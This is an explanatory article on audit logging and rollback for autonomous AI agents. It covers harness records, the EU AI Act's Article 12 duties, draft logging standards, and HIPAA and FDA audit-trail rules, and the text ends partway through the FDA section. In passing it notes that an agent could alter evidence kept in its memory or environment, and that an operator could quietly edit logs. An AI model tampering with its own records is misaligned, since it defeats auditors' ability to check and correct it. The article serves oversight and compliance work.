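# Audit logging and rollback for autonomous AI agents under compliance rules

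## The records an AI agent leaves and the questions auditors ask

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. Agents now update records, issue payments and send messages, including in hospitals and banks, where staff have long had to document the same actions. Audit logging means recording these actions so that someone other than the operator can check them later. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state after unwanted actions. It depends on the audit log, because a bank cannot reliably reverse an agent's changes without knowing what they were.

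For example, a bank's customer service agent might, in one run, read a customer's account, change the contact address from A to B, obtain a manager's approval for a 500-euro refund, pay the refund and email the customer. If the address change proves wrong a week later, the bank will want to restore A and will have to explain how B got on file. The refund may have been proper, but the manager's approval for it did not cover the address change.

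### How a run proceeds

The model in an AI agent only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models never run an operation on their own. The model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Engineers call the surrounding code the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for everything that executes between two calls to the model, which includes assembling the model's input, running its tool calls and storing its history.

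For the address change, the harness first sends the model the bank's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to set this customer's address to B. The harness passes the call to the customer database and receives a confirmation. It then sends the model a new request containing everything so far plus the confirmation. The model returns its next tool call, and the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call.

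Each round of tool use leaves two entries. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a pair from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One entry holds the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. The other holds the output and the same identifier, so a reader can match the result to the request. Neither entry, as printed, includes a time or a person's name.

A manager approves the refund after the model requests the payment and before the harness executes it. The harness holds the payment, asks the manager, and proceeds once the manager agrees. It doesn't have to pass any of this to the model. Unless the harness writes an approval record (stored evidence that a named person allowed a specific action, with its scope and time), the stored conversation may contain only a payment request followed by a payment result, as it would if nobody had been asked.

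The agent's closing message is also weak evidence. A Codex turn always ends with a message from the model, often a statement that the job is done, and a bank's agent might end by reporting that it has paid the refund. Because the model generates that report, the payment tool's result is better evidence, and the bank's own ledger is better still.

The bank cannot observe some tools as they run. Anthropic executes web searches and certain code on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several of these operations before the bank's application receives anything. The application then receives a list of what ran and what came back, so the bank's record of those steps can be only as complete as Anthropic's response.

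### Where the data ends up

Shah and Kathrotia sort an agent's data into four stores. The working context is the model's input for the current call. The session history is the full transcript of one run, kept outside the prompt. Persistent memory carries information from one run to the next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, which for the bank means the customer database, the payment system and the mail server.

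People most often confuse the working context with the session history, because the two have the same content at the start of a run and differ only as it grows. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which shortens the working context by summarising or dropping older parts. In Codex, the shortened context includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. This item helps the agent continue, but an auditor cannot read it.

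Messages that compaction removes can be recovered only if they have been stored, according to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agent service. The service therefore writes each event to a session log outside both the harness and the environment where the agent's code runs. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's engineers had originally put the log, harness and environment in a single container (an isolated package of running software), so the session was lost when the container failed.

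The bank could easily miss a copy of the error in the agent's persistent memory. If the agent saved a note that this customer lives at B, correcting the customer database would leave the note in place, and a later run could act on the wrong address again. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files with an audit log of changes, which a developer can use to find the agent and session behind a memory and to restore an earlier version. Without such a history, an organisation would have to search for the note by its content.

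Shah and Kathrotia put approvals and the audit log in a separate control store that the agent cannot modify. An agent can alter evidence kept in its environment or persistent memory, and a rollback can erase evidence kept in the session history. If the bank rolled the agent's session back to just before the address change, the rollback could delete the record of the refund that followed, although the money would still be gone.

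### Kinds of record

Five terms for records recur in this field. The table applies each of them to the address change.

| Record | Definition | After the address change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log, or transcript | The stored sequence of prompts, model messages and tool results from a run | The request to set the address to B and the tool's confirmation; A appears only if the earlier account lookup returned it |
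| Explicit state | Structured data, kept outside the conversation, showing how things stand at a given moment | Contact address: B |
| Event log | An ordered, append-only list of what happened, one structured entry per event | An entry for the change from A to B, after the account lookup and before the refund |
| Audit trail | A record of who or what created, changed or deleted which data, and when, kept so that others can check it | The change from A to B, with its time, the agent and session that made it and, where a rule demands it, the reason |
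| Checkpoint | A saved copy of state to which a system can later return | The customer record with A in it, provided the system saved a copy beforehand |

One file can fall under several of these headings. Anthropic's session log, for example, is an event log that also preserves the conversation. Explicit state and an event log differ more sharply, because state records the current position while the log records the steps that led to it, although a system built on event sourcing computes its state from the events. A checkpoint can restore only the systems it copies. The bank can restore a database from one, but a message in a customer's inbox and a settled payment are external effects outside the bank's control. Only a compensating action, such as a reclaim, can offset the payment.

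"Audit trail" is the term with official definitions, some based on individual pieces of data and others on whole transactions. The ICH, the international council that writes guidelines for drug trials, takes the first approach in its guideline on good clinical practice, defining an audit trail as metadata about manual or automated actions. The trail should show initial entries and changes to data fields, "by whom, when and, where applicable, why", and in computerised systems it should be secure, time-stamped and generated by the computer. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, takes the second approach. Its trail must be independently verifiable and sufficient to reconstruct a transaction's sequence of events from start to final result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *audit trail* contains a similar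 definition and a much simpler one, a record of who accessed a system and what operations they performed.

A trail of field changes would work well for the bank's address dispute, which is about one value, but it would be less useful for the refund, where an investigator has to follow a request through an approval to a payment. A log that met only NIST's less demanding definition could show when the agent updated the customer's record but contain neither address.

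In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that approvals and waivers, with their reasons and scope, belong in the same record as the technical data, not in email. Their trail follows a model from training to operation, so it does not by itself cover the individual tool calls of a run. Their objection to email still applies to agents. If a manager approves a refund in a chat message, the bank may have evidence of the approval but struggle to tie it to the payment the agent made.

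### Audit logging, monitoring and debugging

Software teams already collect a lot of data about running agents, mostly for monitoring (watching a live system to notice trouble) and debugging (finding the cause of a fault to fix it). An audit trail is for a reader who wasn't there, may arrive months later, and has no reason to take the operator's word. An engineer can notice that payments have slowed down from a stored sample of one request in a hundred, but an auditor asking about the 500-euro refund needs the record of that specific request.

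The *Logging Cheat Sheet*, a guide for software developers from the security organisation OWASP, similarly distinguishes audit trails from security logs. The two often need to be kept separate because they usually serve different purposes and contain different details. The guide also warns against logging too much, which teams building agents may find hard to avoid when a single run produces hundreds of tool results.

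*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that modern tracing tools still leave gaps. A dashboard can display every prompt and tool name but omit approvals, the caller's identity, the category of data involved and any protection against later edits. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so for rules that depend on earlier events, the checker could do little more than flag risky kinds of action.

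Shah and Kathrotia also ran their own comparison of three kinds of record on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7 per cent of the faults. Standard tracing exposed 23.3 per cent and raised false alarms on 35 per cent of the clean runs. Their fuller record, which adds approvals, the sources of each piece of content and what compaction removed, exposed 98.3 per cent with no false alarms. The planted faults were of the kinds that the extra fields exist to catch, which makes the result less surprising. Still, it shows that a complete list of tool calls can miss an approval used twice or an instruction lost in a summary. The experiment cannot show how often such faults occur in a working bank.

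Another difference is what counts as one item. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) counts approval decisions and delegations to other agents as actions, alongside tool calls, and treats the sequence of actions as the unit of harm. For example, a change of address and a refund are each routine, but a fraud investigator would want to look at them if the change came shortly before the refund. Separate logs in the database and the payment system might never connect the two.

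### Accountability and the five audit questions

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can tell whether the system followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is reconstructing what happened and checking it against the rules. A bank can hire excellent auditors and name a responsible executive for every agent it runs, but the auditors will fail to reach a finding if the harness never recorded who supplied address B.

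In this scheme, a finding consists of the action, its context, a verdict under a stated policy, the responsible party or chain of parties, and the guarantee that protects the evidence. Each of these five parts corresponds to a question.

One question auditors ask is what happened. Nian and colleagues distinguish between coverage, meaning that the action appears in the record, and fidelity, meaning that the record has enough detail to reconstruct the action. An entry that reads "address updated" has coverage but little fidelity, because it omits the old and new addresses.

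Auditors also ask in what context an action happened. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. A record of only the final email would omit the first attempt. The bank would also want to know whether the manager had already refused the refund once. If the log shows no refusal, that may mean that none took place or that the harness did not record it. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might resolve the ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

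An auditor checking an action against a rule can find that it complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that if a rule requires a certain field, and no entry that could bear on the rule contains it, no verdict is possible, however many events the log holds. Suppose the bank requires a manager's approval before any refund. A single ordered log could establish the sequence. If the approval is recorded in one system and the payment in another, an auditor needs reliable times from both, and a thousand other logged tool calls can't replace them. The argument covers only rules that a machine can check against recorded fields, so it doesn't extend to a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, which requires judgment about content.

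Auditors ask who was responsible for an outcome. The answer is often a chain that runs from a user through one or more agents to a tool and an outside service, with a human approval somewhere along it. The customer may have mistyped B, the model may have misread the message, or a database may have returned someone else's details. Traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back to the events, inputs and people that produced it, lets the bank tell these cases apart. It does not settle who pays, and Shah and Kathrotia distinguish finding the step that failed from allocating legal or organisational responsibility.

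Auditors ask whether they can trust the evidence. If the operator or the agent could have altered the log undetected, the auditor can put little trust in the answers to the other four questions. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record.

The five questions make a good checklist but are not yet a tested standard. Nian and colleagues have not formally proved that five are enough, given guidance on how complete a record must be in practice, or fully audited a deployed system. Their supporting experiments use their own tools.

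A gap that matters more for the bank is that none of the five covers whether anyone can undo the action. Nian and colleagues use "recovery" to mean piecing together evidence after the fact. An auditor might correctly establish from the tool call, the agent's permissions and a signed log that the agent had no authority to change the address, yet never learn the old address, A, which the employee needs to correct the file.

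The bank therefore needs to find out what the rules that apply to it require it to record about a run like this one. It also needs to find out which kind of record, the conversation log or explicitly stored state, would let someone reconstruct and reverse what the agent did.

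## Traceability under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no logging rule specifically for AI agents. Its logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in one of the Act's listed uses or regulated products. These duties fall on the provider, which places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The bank with the customer service agent therefore first has to establish whether its agent is high-risk. If it isn't, Article 12 doesn't require anyone to log the change of address, although other rules may.

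### When an agent counts as high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

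Amendments in July 2026 narrowed the product route. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that a system that serves only convenience, automation or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that books maintenance visits for a hospital's infusion pumps would probably not be a safety component, but one that adjusts the dose would be.

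If a system has a use listed in Annex III, its provider may still conclude that it is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. For example, the system might perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. The provider must document that conclusion before the system goes on the market, and must register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which in EU data protection law means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data. An agent that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants almost certainly would not.

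Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This is difficult to apply to agents because the same model and harness can pay refunds and read job applications. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this by taking into account everything the provider publishes. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

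Taken literally, this reading means that a bank could buy a general office agent, use it only for addresses and refunds, and still be the deployer of a high-risk system because the vendor never ruled out recruitment or credit scoring. That result is hard to reconcile with the same draft's description of the high-risk category as limited and proportionate. Management Solutions, a consultancy, lists "complex or agentic systems" among the topics that the guidelines clarify, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

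The Commission's guidelines are late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation anyway, so a provider that departs from it would need to document its reasons.

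The Commission can also add uses to Annex III. In doing so, it must consider, among other criteria, how autonomously a system acts and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count here as easily reversible, even if a technician could restore the underlying record in seconds.

### The postponed dates

The AI Act's high-risk rules, including the logging duties, apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products, so guides written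 before the summer of 2026 give 2 August 2026 as the start of the logging duties.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems placed on the market before the relevant date until their design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the first unit of its type and model was placed on the market before that date, so a provider can keep selling an unchanged design afterwards without new obligations. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

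Providers often replace an agent's underlying model, rewrite its instructions or add tools, and the provision sets no threshold for a "significant" change. Replacing the model in a lending agent looks significant because it could alter every decision the agent makes, while correcting a typing error in the instructions does not. A provider relying on the exemption will need a dated record of its changes, even though the exemption frees it from the Act's logging rules.

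Providers' logging duties may shrink for regulated products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the safety law covering a product gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act. Those articles include the provider's logging duties (Articles 12 and 19) but not the deployer's (Article 26). A device maker's logging duties under the Act could therefore become lighter while the hospital's duty to keep the device's logs stayed the same.

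### What a high-risk system must be able to record

The first paragraph of Article 12, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. A system must be able to record events throughout that period, but the period doesn't determine how long the logs are kept.

Article 12 requires the provider to build a system that can log, but it does not separately require the deployer to keep logging switched on. That duty comes indirectly from Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. Where relevant, those instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider that omits this explanation weakens the deployer's compliance as well as its own.

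Under the second paragraph, the system only has to record events relevant to three purposes. Suppose the bank also runs an agent that assesses loan applications, which is an Annex III use.

The log must help identify situations in which the agent may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A sudden run of refusals for applicants from one district could indicate such a risk. The log must also help identify situations in which the agent may undergo a substantial modification, which is broadly a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Adding a tool that lets the agent consult social media could be such a change, so the log needs some record of the agent's configuration as well as its decisions.

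The log must also support post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects evidence about how its system performs once customers are using it. Which events are relevant depends partly on the provider's monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on such plans, including a voluntary template, so providers of Annex III systems could have as little as three months to use it before the rules apply.

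The remaining purpose is to help the deployer monitor the system. The bank's staff must be able to follow what the lending agent is doing, which they could not do from technical error codes alone.

Across all three purposes, the required level of traceability is whatever is "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Article 12 contains no general list of fields. The only list is in its third paragraph, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log of such a system must contain at least:

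- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This last field relates to a rule in Article 14, on human oversight, that two people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent for the lending agent and does not expressly require its log to name the manager who approved a loan.

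### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Act has one retention period for logs and a much longer one for documents about the system.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs that the system generates automatically | The provider, for logs under its control | Six months | 19 |
| The same logs | The deployer, for logs under its control | Six months | 26(6) |
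| Technical documentation, quality management documents, decisions of outside assessors, declaration of conformity | The provider | Until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service | 18 |

The ten-year file documents the lending agent's design. An authority can learn from it how the provider built and tested the agent and what the agent was supposed to log, but not why the agent refused a particular customer on a particular day. Three years after the refusal, the provider must still have the description of the logging system, but the log entry may have been lawfully deleted.

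Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period must also be appropriate to the system's intended purpose. A bank would have trouble defending a decision to delete a lending agent's logs after six months if borrowers regularly complain after nine. Other EU or national law can change the period, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law, which may require earlier deletion. The online guide Agent Liability EU gives a one-year minimum for deployers that exercise public authority, but the European Commission's *Article 26* page contains no such period.

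An authority can obtain logs under the provider's control by making a reasoned request to the provider. The Digital Omnibus adds a stronger power over agents developed by the same company or group as their underlying model. The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, generally has exclusive competence over these agents and may order an operator to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. A retention order could therefore override the normal deletion schedule for an agent from a large model developer.

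Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow those instructions, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. They must report serious incidents immediately.

The Act treats monitoring and logs differently for banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law. It deems an institution that complies with those governance rules to have met the monitoring obligation. It has no such clause for logs. The institution must keep them as part of its documentation under financial services law, whether it is the provider or the deployer, and that law's retention periods and supervisors apply. It is less clear whether "the monitoring obligation" includes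 the duties to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents, which appear in the same subparagraph, so a cautious bank would assume that those duties still apply.

### Tamper-evidence, tool calls and model reasoning

Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration shows, and it does not mention hash chains or any other technique for achieving this. Vendors and compliance guides frequently claim that it does require tamper-evident logs, and they often attribute more to the article than it contains. The closest provision is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Its examples are attacks on training data and on the model's inputs. Article 15 would not obviously cover an operator that quietly edits its own log, which is the case that worries an auditor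 most, because the operator is not an unauthorised outsider.

Article 12 requires an agent to log only the tool calls that are relevant to the three purposes. Calls that change a record, move money or decide an application would nearly always be relevant, but many others would not, such as a lending agent's lookup of branch opening hours. Nobody can be sure in advance which lookups will matter, and a routine address search becomes important evidence if it returned someone else's details. Logging every call is therefore a reasonable engineering choice, but it also means storing more personal data, which the provider or deployer then has to justify.

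Article 12 does not require a record of the model's reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer. Article 13 covers explanation. It requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and the instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain that output. A provider could meet this requirement for a lending agent by listing the factors behind each refusal, without storing the reasoning text.

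Some errors come from reading the biometric list as a general rule. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* lists an activation timestamp, the input database, the identity of human reviewers and the system's configuration as mandatory for all high-risk systems. The first three resemble the fields for biometric identification. Article 12 does not mention configuration, although recording it would help identify substantial modifications. Logging the extra fields will not harm a company, but the company may assume the list is complete and fail to log what its agent did.

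Agent Liability EU also describes the required log as one from which someone can reconstruct what the system did at the time of an alleged failure. That would be a sensible rule, and the bank's customer needs such a log for the dispute about addresses A and B. Article 12 is weaker. Its purposes are to detect risks and monitor a system's operation, and a log could serve both with an entry that shows the agent changed an address but omits the old value. In Nian and colleagues' terms, Article 12 creates some duty of coverage and leaves fidelity to the provider's judgment.

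### The two draft standards

Two technical standards in preparation are supposed to turn the AI Act's phrase "events relevant for" into requirements that engineers can implement. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard written for the Act by a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how the international and European standards fit together. Under a 1991 agreement, ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice. The international standard supplies the technical specification. The European standard refers to it, fits it into the regulatory framework and adds an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. The mapping matters legally because a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standard's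 reference in its Official Journal. This means the authority must start by assuming that the provider complied. Providers may choose another method, but they must document it and make the case for compliance themselves.

The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents whose content forms part of its own requirements, along with drafts on risk management and quality management. A provider therefore can't apply the standard without also using those documents.

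Its main chapter defines an event, links logging to levels of traceability, and then sorts the events to log into five classes:

- events that help to analyse hazardous situations relevant to a system presenting a risk
- other events that help to analyse hazards to health, safety or fundamental rights
- events that indicate a potential substantial modification
- events for post-market monitoring
- events that support the deployer in monitoring the system's operation

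These classes closely follow the purposes in Article 12, with the risk purpose split in two. They are organised by what a log is for, so there is no separate class for "tool call" or "approval". A provider of an agent would have to work out that a payment belongs under hazards and a new tool under modifications. The draft includes requirements for identifying which events to log and for continually reassessing that choice, which suits agents because their tools and tasks change after release. The draft also has clauses on storage, retention, privacy and log protection, so any specific duty to secure logs is more likely to come from the standard than from Article 12.

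Neither document was final when Smith described their status in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft international standard, the last stage before publication. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, was further behind, at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. Its cover carries a warning that it may change without notice, so an agent advertised as compliant with the draft may not comply with the final standard. The European Union's amending regulation commits the Commission to having supporting measures in place in due time, but the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are delayed again.

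### A general-purpose agent that sifts job applications

Suppose an employer subscribes to a general-purpose office agent, connects the agent to its recruitment mailbox and applicant database, and instructs it to reject unqualified applicants and rank the rest. This use is high-risk because Annex III covers AI for recruitment, including the filtering of applications. The exemption for low-risk tasks is not available because ranking people is profiling. Who counts as the provider depends largely on what the vendor wrote before the employer signed up.

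Under the draft guidelines, if the vendor advertised the agent as an assistant for any office task, recruitment was already part of its intended purpose. The vendor is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is its deployer. The same holds if the vendor banned recruitment in its terms of service but showed a CV-screening example on its website.

If the vendor excluded recruitment clearly and consistently in all its materials, the employer changes the agent's intended purpose by using it for recruitment. Article 25 then treats the employer, not the vendor, as the provider of that specific system. The employer takes on the conformity assessment, the technical documentation and the duty to ensure that the agent can keep logs. The vendor must normally still help by providing documentation, known limitations and technical access. Under Article 25(2), however, it has no such duty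 if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, and excluding recruitment can have that effect.

Article 25(4) may restore some of that help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including the AI model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It is doubtful that an employer could invoke this against a vendor that had forbidden the use. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by a fine, but the paragraphs apply to a recruitment agent only from 2 December 2027.

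It is also unclear when unusual use becomes a change of purpose. The Act separately recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. If a recruiter pastes forty CVs into the agent once, against the vendor's terms, that looks like misuse. Permanently connecting the agent to the applicant database, with written instructions for ranking, looks much more like a new purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may clarify the distinction. An employer can also become the provider by putting its own name or trademark on an agent that was already high-risk.

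The duties to keep logs then depend on where each log sits.

| Log | If the vendor is the provider | If the employer is the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Session log on the vendor's servers | The vendor keeps it for at least six months | The vendor has no duty under Article 19; the employer has one only if it controls the log |
| Copy of the session log exported to the employer | The employer keeps it as deployer | The employer keeps it as provider and deployer |
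| Change history of the applicant database | Probably outside both articles, because the database generates it | The same |
| Request records at the company that supplies the model | No duty on that company merely as supplier; the vendor can secure access by agreement | The same, except that the employer needs the agreement |

The session log on the vendor's servers is probably the most detailed record of why the agent rejected someone, but when the employer is the provider, possibly nobody has a duty under the Act to keep it. Even so, an employer that could not access the logs would struggle to show that its system allows for automatic logging. In practice, the employer should not use the agent for this task unless its contract gives it an export of each run.

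The database's change history may be the only reliable evidence that an application moved from "received" to "rejected", and when, but it is not clearly a log that the AI system generated. An employer that keeps only what Article 26(6) covers could therefore have the agent's request to reject an applicant but no confirmation from the database that the rejection took effect.

Suppose a rejected applicant complains after eight months. A party that kept its logs for only the minimum six months may have nothing left, and the dispute would then be about whether six months was appropriate for recruitment. The system's date also matters. If the vendor is the provider and first sold this design before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties may not apply to it until it is significantly redesigned. If the employer became the provider by giving the agent a new purpose in 2028, the high-risk system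 dates from 2028, and the employer could hardly rely on the vendor's earlier date.

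## Audit trails in clinical settings

Hospitals, trial sponsors and drug makers kept audit trails long before the EU AI Act, and some of the rules they follow are more exact than the Act's Article 12. Regulators wrote those rules for doctors, nurses and technicians, so only some of the wording fits an AI agent well.

Suppose a hospital runs an agent for Dr Lee, a cardiologist. At 09:14 the agent opens a patient's chart, reads a week of heart-rate measurements and raises the dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, from 25 mg to 50 mg. The hospital has three things to record: the agent's access to the patient's data, the change in dose, and the clinical decision, which is the judgment that 50 mg was right for this patient, along with the grounds for it and the person who answers for it. A good record of one can hide a gap in another. A complete access log may not contain the old dose,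 and a trail with both doses still lacks the reason for the increase.

### Who looked at the patient's data

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs access to electronic patient data. It applies to health plans, most healthcare providers, and the contractors that handle patient data for them, known as business associates. It would therefore usually cover a company that hosts a hospital's agent.

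The rule's audit-control standard is a single sentence with no list of fields to log. *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, calls for "hardware, software, and/or procedural mechanisms that record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient information. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), a newsletter from the US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, confirms that the rule specifies neither what information to collect from a log nor how often to review it. Each hospital has to decide both based on its own risk analysis and technical capabilities.

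The newsletter describes three common kinds of trail. An application trail covers files opened and records created, read, edited or deleted. A system-level trail covers log-on attempts, with the time and the device. A user trail covers what a user does, including all commands "directly initiated by the user". The agent's access to the chart would appear in the application trail much as a nurse's would. The user trail is harder to apply, because Dr Lee started the agent but did not directly initiate its commands.

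National Law Review's *$5.5 Million HIPAA Settlement Underscores Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) describes a case at Memorial Healthcare, a Florida hospital group, that affected 115,143 people and involved the login credentials of a former employee of an affiliated physician's office. In *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls*, HHS insisted that organisations must review their logs regularly, because otherwise insiders can hide what they did. A log entry made with a former employee's credentials looks valid, so a hospital will notice the problem only if somebody checks the log against the staff list.

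The hospital's duty to log access also covers the agent's own records. The agent's transcript includes tool results with the patient's heart-rate measurements, so the system that stores it holds patient data, and an engineer who opens the transcript to fix a bug is viewing that data. If the hospital logs every view of the chart but no views of the transcripts, its record of who accessed patient data is incomplete.

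The Security Rule requires a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity". A separate provision limits access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. An agent can therefore have its own access rights, but the text does not clearly require it to have its own identifier, because a program is not usually called a "user".

*HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a rule HHS proposed in the Federal Register, would require a unique identifier for every user and every technology asset. A hospital could then distinguish each one's activity, whether it was a person, hardware, a software program or a device. The hospital would have to monitor and record activity in real time, including accessing, modifying, copying and deleting data. This duty would extend to systems that hold no patient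 data but could affect its security, so it would probably cover an agent's harness even if the hospital kept patient data out of the harness's stored history.

The proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule are not yet law. HHS now projects final action in July 2027 instead of May 2026, according to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026). *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the rulemaking has also moved from the "final rule stage" to "long-term actions" and treats the new date as only a projection. According to HHS's page about the proposal, the current rule remains in effect in the meantime. A hospital that gives its agent a separate identifier today is following good practice and a proposed rule, and perhaps the best reading of the existing one.

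### Whether access logs must last six years

Lawyers and auditors disagree about whether HIPAA's six-year retention period covers raw audit logs. The provision, in eCFR's *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*, covers an organisation's security policies and a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires the organisation to document. The six years run from the date the document was created or was last in effect, whichever is later.

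Schellman, an audit firm, sets out the arguments for and against reading the documentation rule as requiring audit logs to be kept for six years. HHS describes audit trails as records of system activity, and the rule uses the word "activity", so a log entry could count as required documentation. However, the HHS newsletter on audit controls gives no retention period, which would be a strange omission if the rule covered every log.

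The narrower reading, that the six-year retention requirement does not cover individual log entries, is the better one. The audit-control standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity, which is different from a duty to document each activity. The phrase "last in effect" also makes no sense for a log entry, though it does for a policy. The 2025 proposal supports this reading because it would have organisations retain records of activity for as long as their own policies determined. HHS would hardly have needed that provision if it thought six years already applied. The proposal also gives the broader reading some support, because HHS wanted to make explicit that organisations must document each action and activity the rule requires. However, it remains unclear whether the rule "requires" an individual chart view.

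Dr Lee's hospital must keep its policy on which charts the agent may open for six years after replacing it. It probably has to keep reports of log reviews for the same period, but probably not the raw log of what the agent opened. If the hospital deleted that log after a year, it might well comply with HIPAA and still be unable to tell a patient in the third year whether the agent had read her psychiatric notes.

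### What changed in the record

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule 21 CFR Part 11 has stricter requirements for changes to records than HIPAA does. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as manufacturing records for a drug or the data behind a clinical trial. It does not normally cover an ordinary prescription on a hospital ward.

eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* contains the audit-trail clause, paragraph (e). A closed system is one in which the people responsible for the records also control access. Such a system needs secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete records, and "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information". The organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes and make it available to the FDA for review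 and copying.

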